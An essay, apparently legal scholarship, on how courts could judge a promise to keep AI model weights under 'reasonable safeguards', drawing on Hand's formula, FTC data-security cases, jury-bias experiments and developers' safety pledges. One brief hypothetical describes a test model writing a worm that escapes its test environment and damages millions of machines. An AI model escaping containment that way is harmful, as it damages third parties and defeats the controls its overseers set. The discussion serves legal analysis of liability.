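Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the *Anna C*'s owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, and he left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. The bargee had invented a story to explain his absence, which Hand took as evidence that he had no excuse. Hand left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and allowed that custom might settle it.

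As written, the formula suits a precaution that removes a risk entirely. Most precautions only reduce the risk, so P should be how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Hand in effect applied the formula this way when he made the barge owner bear a share of the loss from the sinking but not from the collision, because a bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose.

Suppose a theft of A's weights would cause losses of $800 million, and a new access control costing $4 million a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 3 percent to 2 percent. The control would prevent expected losses of 0.01 × $800 million = $8 million a year, twice its cost, so leaving it out would be negligent. If it cut the chance by only a quarter of a percentage point, it would prevent only $2 million a year in expected losses, and A could reasonably do without it.

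The test's weakness is that nobody knows these probabilities. Thefts of model weights are too rare to yield a reliable frequency, and the attackers change. If honest experts put the reduction anywhere between 0.1 and 2 percentage points, the control is worth between $0.8 million and $16 million a year, and both sides can use the formula to support their case.

It is more useful to ask how much a precaution must reduce the annual chance of theft to justify its cost. The $4 million control would have to reduce it by half a percentage point, which is within the experts' range. A $100,000 control would have to reduce it by only about one-eightieth of a point, far below even the most sceptical estimate, so a court could find A negligent without deciding which estimate is right. The tugs' radios were a precaution of this kind. Defences against a foreign intelligence service are harder to assess.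 If they cost $400 million a year, they would have to cut the annual chance of theft by 50 percentage points to be worthwhile against a loss of $800 million, but by only 0.4 points against a loss of $100 billion. The verdict would then depend on how much harm the stolen model could do, which is also disputed.

Goetz and Scott's single-owner test for "best efforts" uses a similar calculation but counts only the losses of the two parties to the contract. Hand's formula can also include harm to people outside the contract, which may be most of the total harm from a dangerous model.

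### Who may tell the court what care requires

In a technical negligence case, the claimant normally calls an expert to say what competent people in the field do, why they do it and how the defendant's conduct differed. Jurors need this help to judge whether a developer should have kept its model weights on an isolated network, though not to judge whether a shopkeeper should have mopped up a spill. The standard of care in a technical case is therefore largely what the judge or jury accepts from the experts.

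American federal judges first decide whether an expert witness may give an opinion at all. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the party must show this to be more likely than not. The leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), concerned birth defects that two families blamed on a morning-sickness drug. The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the expert's method can be tested and has been, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Before *Daubert*, many courts considered only general acceptance, and New York's state courts still do. In *Kumho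 Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to testimony from engineers and others who rely on experience, but let judges choose which factors suit the subject.

Excluding an expert's testimony can end a case, because the claimant may then have no evidence of what reasonable care required. The risk of exclusion in a case about an AI developer's security depends on what the expert plans to say.

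An expert who says that company A lacked a control nearly all similar companies use is relying more on facts about those companies than on a scientific method. The other side will ask how many companies the expert examined and how, which is hard to answer when developers keep their security arrangements secret.

An expert might instead try to break into A's systems. This method can have an error rate. If A's engineers planted 20 flaws and the expert's team found 15, the team missed a quarter of them. But that rate covers only flaws that A's engineers thought to plant. It is weak evidence of how often the team would miss flaws that a foreign intelligence service would find, and it may be out of date once A rebuilds the system.

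The hardest expert opinion to defend is an estimate of how many percentage points a safeguard would have taken off the chance of theft, which is what applying Hand's formula requires. Measuring the accuracy of such estimates requires comparing many of them with what later happened, and too few thefts of model weights are known for such a record to exist. An expert can still explain the reasoning behind an estimate, but a judge may conclude that the number has no reliable basis.

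General acceptance is also hard to interpret in a field a few years old. Few people have protected the weights of a leading model, and most of them did so while working for the companies whose conduct would be at issue. If their agreement defined acceptance, the industry could set its own standard through its witnesses, which Hand refused to let the tug owners do. Security engineers in general are more numerous and more independent, but A would say that they have never faced its problem. If the field comes to accept RAND's five security levels as a vocabulary, an expert could at least testify that A's defences were at level two when A had said they were at level three.

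B's safest choice is an expert who relies on older knowledge. Restricting access, logging copies and installing software updates are decades-old practices, and they protect model weights much as they protect bank records. The risk that a court will exclude the expert also matters less when a judge sits without a jury, as in Delaware's Court of Chancery, because the judge can hear a doubtful opinion and give it little weight. Experimenters have studied a separate problem, which is how far experts favour the side that pays them.

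### Notice of a general standard

Data security is the closest precedent for a duty to maintain "reasonable safeguards". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In the 2000s, it began treating poor security as unfair, without first issuing a general rule on what good security required.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times and took data on more than 619,000 customers. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that it had received no fair notice of the particular security measures the law demanded, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). By statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The judges read this as a cost-benefit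 test, similar to Hand's formula, that includes the probability and size of the harm and the cost of stronger security. They held that a company is not entitled to a standard precise enough to remove every close call. It has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful.

Wyndham's case was not close. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points and no encryption on certain customer files, not merely weak versions of each, and that it let some users keep factory-set passwords. The judges added that after the second break-in Wyndham could hardly have been unaware of the danger. They also rejected its argument that a company robbed by criminals cannot have treated its customers unfairly, since a foreseeable crime does not excuse the company that made it easy. Courts would give the same answer to an AI developer that made this argument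 after its model weights were stolen.

The court also considered where Wyndham could have looked for guidance. In 2007 the FTC had published a guidebook with a checklist for a sound security plan. The agency recommended firewalls, strong passwords, prompt updates and encryption, but did not say that the law required any of them. It had also published several complaints against other companies. The judges printed a table pairing allegations from a 2006 complaint against the payment processor CardSystems with very similar ones against Wyndham. They considered the settlements in such cases much less helpful, because the companies admitted nothing and promised only future measures.

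The *Wyndham* decision is limited in two ways. The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security was in fact unfair. It also applied a lenient test of notice, partly because of Wyndham's own arguments. Companies are entitled to a much clearer warning when a court defers to an agency's reading of the law, but Wyndham had insisted seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. The judges accepted that position and asked only whether the statute itself gave notice.

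### An order that no court could enforce

A general standard may be clear enough to judge past conduct but too vague as an instruction for future conduct. The FTC learned this in its case against LabMD, a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a music-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security firm, downloaded the file in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

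An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint because the agency had not proved that substantial injury was likely, but the FTC's commissioners reversed the decision. According to the law firm Paul Hastings' note *11th Circuit to FTC*, they held that a practice may be unfair if the possible injury is large, even when its likelihood is low. This standard makes the agency's case easier to prove when the probability of injury is unknown, but it gives companies little guidance, since a large enough possible loss can justify almost any precaution.

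The commissioners ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and appropriate to its size and the sensitivity of its data. The order would have lasted at least 20 years, although LabMD had already stopped operating. LabMD appealed, and Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, struck the order down. He assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had been negligent and that its negligence was an unfair practice, but he found the remedy defective.

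Tjoflat imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's programme lacked some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. Because the order does not include x, the judge has no basis for choosing between them and cannot find a violation. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could return to demand y and then z, until the court was in effect managing the company.

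Courts choose between opposing experts in every technical negligence trial, and nobody concludes that the duty of care is unenforceable. The example differs because a company that disobeys a court order faces penalties for contempt, and the agency must prove the disobedience by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. Evenly matched experts would defeat a negligence claim too, but a claimant whose evidence was slightly stronger would win. Some of the order's terms were also easy to check, such as the duty to name an employee responsible for security. *Policing Cyberspace*, a law review comment on the case, argues that the decision significantly constrains the FTC's authority and adds to the confusion about it.

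Under the model clause, if B sues for an agreed sum after a theft, the court judges A's past conduct on the balance of probabilities, and Tjoflat's objection does not apply. The objection does apply if B asks a federal court to order A to "maintain reasonable safeguards" from now on, because an injunction must describe the required acts in reasonable detail. Security has no single aim or natural end, unlike the antitrust clearance that Verisk must seek.

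### Listed controls and outside assessors

The FTC changed its orders in response. In *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), Andrew Smith, then director of its consumer protection bureau, described seven orders from the previous year, including those against the credit bureau Equifax and the router maker D-Link. Each still required a comprehensive security programme but also named safeguards aimed at the failures in that case, such as encryption, access controls or yearly staff training. Smith wrote that this would make the orders clearer and easier to enforce.

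The FTC used this method in its case against the web-hosting company GoDaddy, which led to a final order in May 2025. The FTC's *GoDaddy Complaint* called the company's security "unreasonable for a company of its size and complexity" and listed standard practices it had failed to follow, including keeping an inventory of its equipment, managing software updates, logging security events and using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The order made many of these practices mandatory. GoDaddy must require multi-factor authentication from all staff and from customers who use its hosting tools, and must report thefts of customer data within ten days of discovering them, according to teiss' *FTC finalizes security order against GoDaddy over data breach failures*. It must also limit the rate of requests to certain connections and monitor traffic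 over them for possible attacks, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

Some of these duties are easier to verify than others. System settings show whether every employee needs a second proof of identity, but a company can monitor traffic closely or hardly at all, and the order would need more detail for anyone to distinguish the two.

The FTC relies on outside assessors for matters that no list settles. LabMD's order had already required a qualified professional to certify the programme every two years, but the court still vacated the order. The newer orders give assessors less freedom to accept a company's account of itself. Smith explained that assessors must identify the evidence for their conclusions, including samples they chose themselves, interviews and documents, and must give the FTC their working papers on request. Every two years, the agency can refuse to approve a poor assessor,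 which forces the company to hire another. A senior officer must also certify compliance each year. Such an assessor could solve part of B's problem, because it would see what A does inside its systems without A having to show them to a competitor.

Neither change fully answers Tjoflat's objection. The lists of controls have made a core of each new order enforceable, but the orders keep the general duty to run a comprehensive programme. A company that had every listed control but was careless elsewhere could still raise the same objection.

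Lists have also become proxies for reasonable security outside the orders. When Wyndham settled in December 2015, the order treated certification under the payment card industry's security standard as compliance with the company's duty to run a security programme for card data. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence to negligence claims over data breaches if their programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the government's standards institute, NIST. A published list is easy to apply, and companies can learn from it in advance what a court will look for. But it also brings back the problem of companies working to satisfy the list rather than to improve their security, and attackers can read the list as well.

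Few of these proxies are backed by evidence that they reduce break-ins. Smith cites one exception, a 2013 study that found breaches were about 35 percent less likely at companies with an information technology executive in top management. That association may not be causal, because companies that promote such an executive may also be more careful in other ways.

There is much less guidance on protecting model weights than there was on protecting hotel computers in 2008. Wyndham could have consulted an official checklist and several complaints about the same failures. An AI developer can consult RAND's scale and competitors' published policies, but there is no series of cases in which an authority has called a particular way of storing weights unreasonable.

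### A standard of care for AI developers

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that companies building the most capable models already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their work foreseeably endangers, whether or not they have promised anything. In one of their examples, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages millions of machines. A court would consider expert opinion and any relevant statute, and would generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Developers that had themselves warned about misuse would find it harder to call that misuse unforeseeable.

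Courts are unlikely to develop a detailed standard soon. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that the great majority of viable claims settle first. For example, in 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss an early case against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. In January 2026 news came that the parties had agreed to settle, so no court decided what care the company should have taken.

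Many scholars would replace negligence with stricter rules for AI, which might make even a careful developer pay for harm. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence with some reservations. His main reason is that it is flexible enough to cover very different kinds of harm. Product liability law mostly concerns goods that a company has sold or distributed, so it may not cover a model that is used only inside the company or has been stolen. Negligence covers both cases, including a failure to secure the weights. It also lets a court consider the benefits of releasing a model, whereas stricter rules may discourage release. He mentions a rival proposal, from Chinmayi Sharma among others, to hold developers to a professional standard like that of doctors. Courts in medical cases usually defer to the profession's own practice, so that approach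 could give industry custom more influence than Hand allowed.

Negligence law would not give B a substitute for the model clause. As Ramakrishnan explains, negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If thieves use A's weights to attack a hospital's computers and patients are hurt, the patients may have a claim against A. If the thieves undercut B's prices, B probably can't recover in negligence because its loss is purely financial, so its right to compensation depends on the contract.

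He also proposes to make breach easier to prove. A claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model behaved in a way that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or that was clearly at odds with what people may expect of a safe product. This would help someone defrauded by a chatbot but not B, because a theft of weights is not a malfunction of the model, and a capable enough thief may succeed against a careful developer.

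Ramakrishnan's most serious reservation is that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. Society depends heavily on developers to find these risks, so he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". Suppose a $2 million evaluation might reveal that a model can help users commit serious crimes. If it does, the developer can no longer treat P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, as small. Reasonable care may then require safeguards costing $50 million, and the claimant in any later lawsuit will rely on the evaluation report. A developer that never runs the evaluation saves the $2 million, may avoid the $50 million, and leaves the claimant to prove what the evaluation would have shown.

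Ignorance of a danger is not a complete defence, because a careful developer looks for foreseeable dangers. Courts have held a failure to look against defendants before, including Falstaff, which had not studied how closing its depot would affect Ballantine's sales, and the barge owner, who had barely inspected the pumps. But the problems in those cases were easy to observe, since Falstaff had a duty to promote a beer whose sales could be counted, and the pumps failed in a storm. Someone harmed by an AI model might have to show that a reasonable developer would have run an existing test, that the test would have found the danger, and that the developer would have acted on the result in time. Each step needs expert evidence, and experts are still determining which tests work. Developers therefore have some incentive not to look for dangers, though it is weaker than it first appears, and nobody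 yet knows how much testing it has prevented.

The FTC's orders show that a regulator can weaken this incentive. LabMD's order required the company to keep any document that called its compliance into question and to show it to the agency on request. If nobody had investigated, there would have been no such document to keep, but assessors under newer orders must look for evidence themselves. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion about AI and wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers properly investigate their models' risks. Two developers could do something similar by contract if each promised to run a named test by a certain date.

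## Experiments on how people and experts judge reasonableness

Judges and jurors must use judgment to apply Hand's formula and the Delaware tests, usually long after the event and with help from experts paid by the parties. Researchers have studied this kind of judgment by giving people the same facts except for one detail, such as whether an accident happened.

### Between the average and the ideal

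In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) asked what amount people have in mind when they call something reasonable. In his largest experiment, 217 people recruited online estimated thirteen quantities that come up in legal disputes, such as how long a defendant waits for a criminal trial. One group estimated the average amount, another the ideal and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth estimated the "legally reasonable" amount after reading how jurors use the term. Each person gave only one kind of estimate, so nobody could choose a figure midway between two of their earlier answers. The mean estimates for the criminal trial were 17 weeks for the average wait, 7 for the ideal and about 10 for the legally reasonable. The legally reasonable figure fell between the other two for 11 of the 13 quantities, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance. Two smaller experiments,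 with 48 and 59 people, gave similar results for everyday quantities such as hours of television.

The question closest to a safeguards promise was what share of its profits a car maker spends on additional safety features. People put the average share at 12.8 percent, the ideal at 22.2 percent and the legally reasonable share at 18.5 percent. The group that had not read about jurors put the reasonable share at 31.6 percent, above the ideal. The groups were too small for the answer to any single question to be reliable, so the evidence is the pattern across all the questions.

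In *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025), Tobia and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine countries, the legally reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of the two, for at least 85 percent of the 33 questions. In India it did so for only 30 percent, no better than chance. Indian respondents also put the ideal share of bullied schoolchildren above the average share, so the questions may not have worked there. Counting ties makes the overall result look stronger, and without them Lithuania drops from 100 percent to 48.5 percent. A separate group of 53 Polish legal experts showed the same pattern as other Poles, which suggests that legal training does not remove it.

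If a court read the model clause this way, "reasonable safeguards" would mean more than developers usually do and less than the best they could do. That supports B's argument that the safeguards must be reasonable as well as customary. But the experiments don't show how much more than usual a developer would have to do. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also don't show how far below the reasonable amount someone must fall before people call the conduct unreasonable. People also rely on their own idea of the average. Most can guess how much television others watch, but few jurors know how a typical AI developer guards its weights, so they would have to learn the average from expert witnesses.

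Other experiments have tested whether people weigh costs and benefits as Hand's formula requires. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger 2021) reports four. In the first, 99 Americans read negligence cases. Some were told that 90 percent of people in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution at issue, and others were told 10 percent. Jaeger also varied whether the precaution cost less than the harm it would prevent. Verdicts depended on how common the precaution was, but not on this cost comparison. The instructions defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which may have steered participants towards custom, but real jurors hear similar wording.

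*The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) reports five later experiments with 1,046 people, in which cost had some effect. Participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost. But they gave the probability of harm more weight than the Hand formula does, even after learning exactly what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing $800 million and a 0.01 percent chance of losing $80 billion both have an expected loss of $8 million. The formula treats them alike, but Jaeger's participants would probably have been more forgiving in the second case. Jurors might therefore demand less protection against an unlikely theft with catastrophic consequences than the formula would require.

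People with different training may apply different tests of reasonableness. When Jaeger tried his materials on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all of them used cost-benefit analysis. Tobia and colleagues describe a survey of more than 600 American law professors in which 84 percent thought custom should inform what is reasonable and 70 percent thought what is good or fair should, but only 40 percent chose efficiency.

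### Judging a precaution after the accident

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was more likely or easier to foresee than it seemed beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested its effect on negligence judgments by playing a half-hour recording with slides to 76 Stanford students. In the scenario, a city had built a drawbridge that nobody needed to raise in winter. If ice or a loose boat got stuck under the bridge, the river could flood unless an operator was there to raise it. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so under Hand's formula the city should hire one if the annual chance of a flood was above 10 percent.

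One group of students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before the first winter, and 6 of 25 (24 percent) would have hired the operator. Two other groups heard nearly identical testimony at a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery. In the first trial group, 15 of 26 students (58 percent) held the city liable for not hiring an operator. In the second, the judge warned students about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, as 14 of 25 (56 percent) still held the city liable.

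The students decided individually, without jury deliberation, and nobody told the trial groups that the bakery had the burden of proof. A trial may also encourage people to assign blame, as a planning meeting does not. The warning may have failed because it only asked students to think about other outcomes. In the earlier experiments where this technique worked, participants had to state reasons things might have gone differently. Conklin (2022) is more optimistic in *I Knew It All Along* and presents a jury instruction as a promising remedy.

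Some of the difference between the groups could reflect sound reasoning. Suppose someone thinks before the winter that the annual chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent. A flood in the first year is three times as probable under the higher figure, so after one occurs, that person should think 15 percent three times as likely as 5 percent. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues more generally that an outcome can be legitimate evidence of the earlier risk. But the legal test is what the city should have known when it decided, and the judge in the recording told the students so. The same distinction applies to stolen model weights. The theft is fair evidence against A if it exposes a missing control that A could have noticed at the time, but not if it exposes a technique that nobody had seen before.

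Jurors may also find this distinction hard because of how they ordinarily use the word "reasonable". *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* reports three studies suggesting that the word's ordinary meaning itself depends on how things turned out. If so, a judge who tells jurors to ignore the outcome is asking them to depart from that meaning.

*Inside the Judicial Mind* found hindsight bias in a sample of 167 American federal magistrate judges. In a 2016 experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, which Palo Alto University summarised in *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, 84 German judges read a criminal case either with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and were therefore more likely to find negligence. The judges were young, with one to eight years of experience, and the difference appeared only when the question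 named the specific harm that had occurred. Earlier studies of judges had mixed results, so the evidence is less settled for judges than for laypeople.

Under the model clause, B would rarely have reason to sue before a theft, so a court would nearly always judge A's safeguards in hindsight. If a careless developer faced a court without having had a theft, its luck might not help it much. Tobia and colleagues cite an experiment in which mock jurors judged a therapist's assessment of how dangerous a patient was. When told that the patient had become violent, 24 percent called the therapist negligent, compared with 6 percent when told that there had been no violence and 9 percent when told nothing about the outcome.

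One possible remedy is to split the trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careful before they hear what happened. They would still know from the lawsuit that something had gone wrong. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest a narrower version, in which an expert witness sees only the information the defendant had at the time. They concede that this would be impossible in a famous case, which the theft of a leading model's weights would certainly be. An assessment written before the theft avoids this problem, because its author could not have known the outcome. The judge in the Alexion case could draw on scientific opinions of roughly this kind, from specialists who had looked at the drug data before the trial.

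### Experts who know which side hired them

When opposing experts disagree in court, payment may have changed their minds, or lawyers may have chosen experts who already held helpful views. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, the experts reviewed four files from real past cases. They scored each offender on two standard instruments, one for psychopathy and one for the risk of another sexual offence.

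Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had, even though both groups had the same files and scoring rules. Not every expert showed this effect. In a real trial, the lawyers' choice of experts would add to it.

The experts did not recognise the problem in themselves. Murrie told Pacific Standard, for its article *Bias in the Court*, that participants usually pointed to people unlike them when the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to such bias. Public employees, for example, suspected private practitioners. An expert's sincere assurance of independence is therefore weak evidence that the expert is independent.

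We can't assume this effect is the same size in computer security, where the experts and their methods are different. It is likely to run in the same direction and could be larger, because Murrie's experts filled in scoring forms with published rules, whereas an expert on "reasonable safeguards" has no such form and more room for judgment. A later study of the same bias, which Palo Alto University summarised in *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, also supports this. If B's expert had to work from incomplete logs, both experts would have gaps to fill, and each could fill them in favour of their own client.

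Courts can limit this bias in several ways. A judge can appoint an expert who owes nothing to either party. That removes the reason for allegiance, but the judge then hears only one person's opinion and may not notice if it is eccentric. In a dispute about model weights, the judge would also struggle to find someone qualified who had never worked for A, B or another developer. English courts can order the parties' experts to meet and write a joint statement setting out where they agree and disagree. This can show that the dispute is only about two or three controls, although each expert still knows which party is paying them.

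A third remedy is blinding, in which an intermediary hires the expert and conceals which side asked for the opinion. Murrie and colleagues' experiment supports blinding indirectly, because only the experts' belief about their employer differed between the groups. Without that belief, this source of disagreement should disappear. The experiment did not test the other two remedies. Blinding would be difficult under the model clause, since an expert who received A's internal security files would soon guess whose safeguards were in dispute. It would be easier for a narrow question, such as whether an unnamed company's access settings met a published standard.

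### How far AI safety experts agree

Expert testimony about a standard of care is more persuasive, and easier to get admitted, if the field shares the expert's view. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, an early measure of such agreement, Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 people from universities, civil society and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The respondents rated 50 statements about what those companies should do, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

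Most respondents agreed with each practice except one, and average agreement across the practices was 85.2 percent. Agreement reached 98 percent for five practices: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, audits by outsiders, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Respondents from AI companies agreed more on average than those from universities or civil society. That would help a claimant, because a developer could less easily dismiss the practices as the wishes of outsiders.

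On this evidence, an expert could have told a court in 2023 that a developer that released a model without testing it for dangerous capabilities had ignored something almost everyone in the field thought necessary. The survey would not help a court judge a developer that did some testing. Suppose one company gives three people a week to attack its model and another gives thirty people three months. Both have done red teaming, and a respondent who strongly agreed that companies should do it has not said whether a week is enough. Most disputes between A and B would be about how much of a safeguard is enough, since neither is likely to omit a well-known one.

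The survey also asked what companies should do, not what they did. It therefore measures what Tobia calls the ideal, and a court that places "reasonable" between the ideal and the average would need separate evidence of the average. To support testimony on how much protection is enough, a survey would have to describe specific levels and ask experts which was the lowest acceptable one. B's expert could testify to a standard if most chose the same level, but if their answers varied widely, A's lawyers could argue that no standard existed.

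### Efforts wording and language models

All these experiments concern what is reasonable or negligent, and none asked people to compare "best efforts" with "reasonable efforts" or "commercially reasonable efforts". Researchers could easily test this by giving several groups the same account of a company's conduct, changing only the promise it had made, and counting how many people in each group found a breach. Matching verdicts across the groups would support Adams's view that the adjectives make no difference. If the verdicts differed, Thau could say that ordinary readers share the negotiators' understanding.

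Some scholars have asked language models, rather than people, to interpret contracts. *Judge AI* (2026), a study of language models as judges, describes work by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who had several models define ambiguous contract terms. Arbel and Hoffman also turned the competing readings into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how close each reading was to the original term. For "flood" in an insurance contract, heavy rainfall was closer than a burst pipe. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) extends this research to whether models can approximate people's judgments of negligence, consent and what a contract means.

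If models could do this reliably, A and B could test a draft clause on thousands of simulated jurors before signing it. But *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found in controlled experiments that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation were not robust and correlated at best moderately with people's answers. Models have since become much stronger, so those results may understate what current ones can do, but better reasoning does not by itself make a model's answers match a jury's.

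*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a different objection: a model may settle on one reading of words whose meaning people dispute. This would be a particular problem for an efforts clause, because the parties may have chosen a vague term deliberately. A clause that divides readers 60 to 40 is riskier to sign than one they all read the same way, and a model that always gives the majority's reading would hide that difference.

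### Random errors and one-way errors

In Calfee and Craswell's model, a court's estimate of effort is wrong by a random amount, which is as likely to favour the developer as to hurt it. Differences between judges are the best example of this error. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, cite a study of American asylum cases in which some judges granted a high percentage of applications and others almost none. A litigant who does not know which judge will hear the case faces something close to random error. Jurors' varying guesses about what other companies do would have a similar effect. Rachlinski and Wistrich add that no study gives a usable estimate of how many decisions such influences distort, so nobody can yet measure the random error in the model.

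Allegiance biases each expert toward the side that hired them, so A's expert and B's expert lean in opposite directions. If the court gives them equal weight, their biases roughly cancel out, but the judge has a wider disagreement to resolve, which amounts to more noise. The biases do not cancel out if one side has the better expert.

Hindsight bias works against the developer in almost every trial that follows a theft, and in the model it has the same effect as a higher standard. If the standard stays at $100 million, the sanction stays at $200 million and the noise is 20, A raises its spending from about $133 million to $153 million when courts underrate its security by $20 million. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) reach a similar result in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, which models company auditors who expect the bias and probably work too hard as a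 result.

With more noise, the same bias has the opposite effect. At a noise of 50, A would spend about $148 million if courts were unbiased. If courts underrate its security by $20 million, A's expected total cost is about $202 million if it complies and about $198 million if it does nothing, so the clause no longer leads A to spend anything.

In theory, A and B could cancel a known bias by lowering the standard by the same $20 million, but they would have to know how large the bias was. Kamin and Rachlinski found that a larger share of students favoured the precaution in the trial groups than in the planning group, but no one can convert that difference into an amount of security spending. Bigus and Georgiou find that two cruder corrections, capping auditors' liability and punishing them only for gross negligence, generally do not help.

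## What AI developers have promised, and how well they kept it

The model clause binds two developers to each other, but real developers have mostly made their safety promises to governments or the public. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, documents describing how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter that developers can sign to help show they comply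 with the EU's AI Act.

### Four kinds of wording

A judge could check some parts of these pledges much more easily than others. The pledges include promises to do something measurable, such as publish a report; to follow the company's own rules or practice; to meet an industry benchmark, such as "best practices"; and to make an open-ended effort.

The White House commitment on model weights, quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), combines three kinds of promise. Limiting access to people "whose job function requires it" is a measurable act, because access settings and job descriptions would show whether a company did it. Companies also promised a programme to detect insider threats, "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This is an inward-facing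 benchmark. Like "priority" in Johnson & Johnson's contract, "most valuable" prevents a company from defending itself by pointing to secrets it neglects. The promise to keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" is open-ended.

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* includes other measurable acts, such as reporting a model's capabilities and limitations, and testing before release "in part by independent experts". The Seoul promise to publish a framework is just as easy to check. Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear on METR's list. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, do not.

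OpenAI made a more detailed promise in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. It promised to assess each new model for four risks and assign each risk a tier from one to three. The risks were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Anyone can check whether a published assessment gives a tier for each risk, but only an expert can judge whether the tiers are right.

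A benchmark based on a developer's own policy is only as strict as that policy. Under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, the company does not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. xAI's framework, in the version METR quoted in December 2025, described procedures that the company "may utilize". That wording leaves xAI free not to use them, so it could hardly break the promise. A developer with a strict policy is therefore exposed to more complaints than one with a loose policy. The EU Code also lets signatories write their own frameworks, but it requires their risk tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

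The Code also sets an industry benchmark by calling for a "state-of-the-art" framework. White House signatories promised to join a forum for adopting "shared standards and best practices". A court would have to rely mainly on the defendant and its rivals to learn what these standards are.

The benchmark a pledge uses can also determine which models it covers. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", so a company could release a model slightly less powerful than the industry leader's without having to apply them. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

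Much of the remaining wording is open-ended. White House signatories "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children. In its framework, Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold. Signatories to the EU Code commit to "adequate" cybersecurity, but that duty is easier to judge because each signatory must also say which attackers its defences should withstand. A court can then compare the defences with the attackers named.

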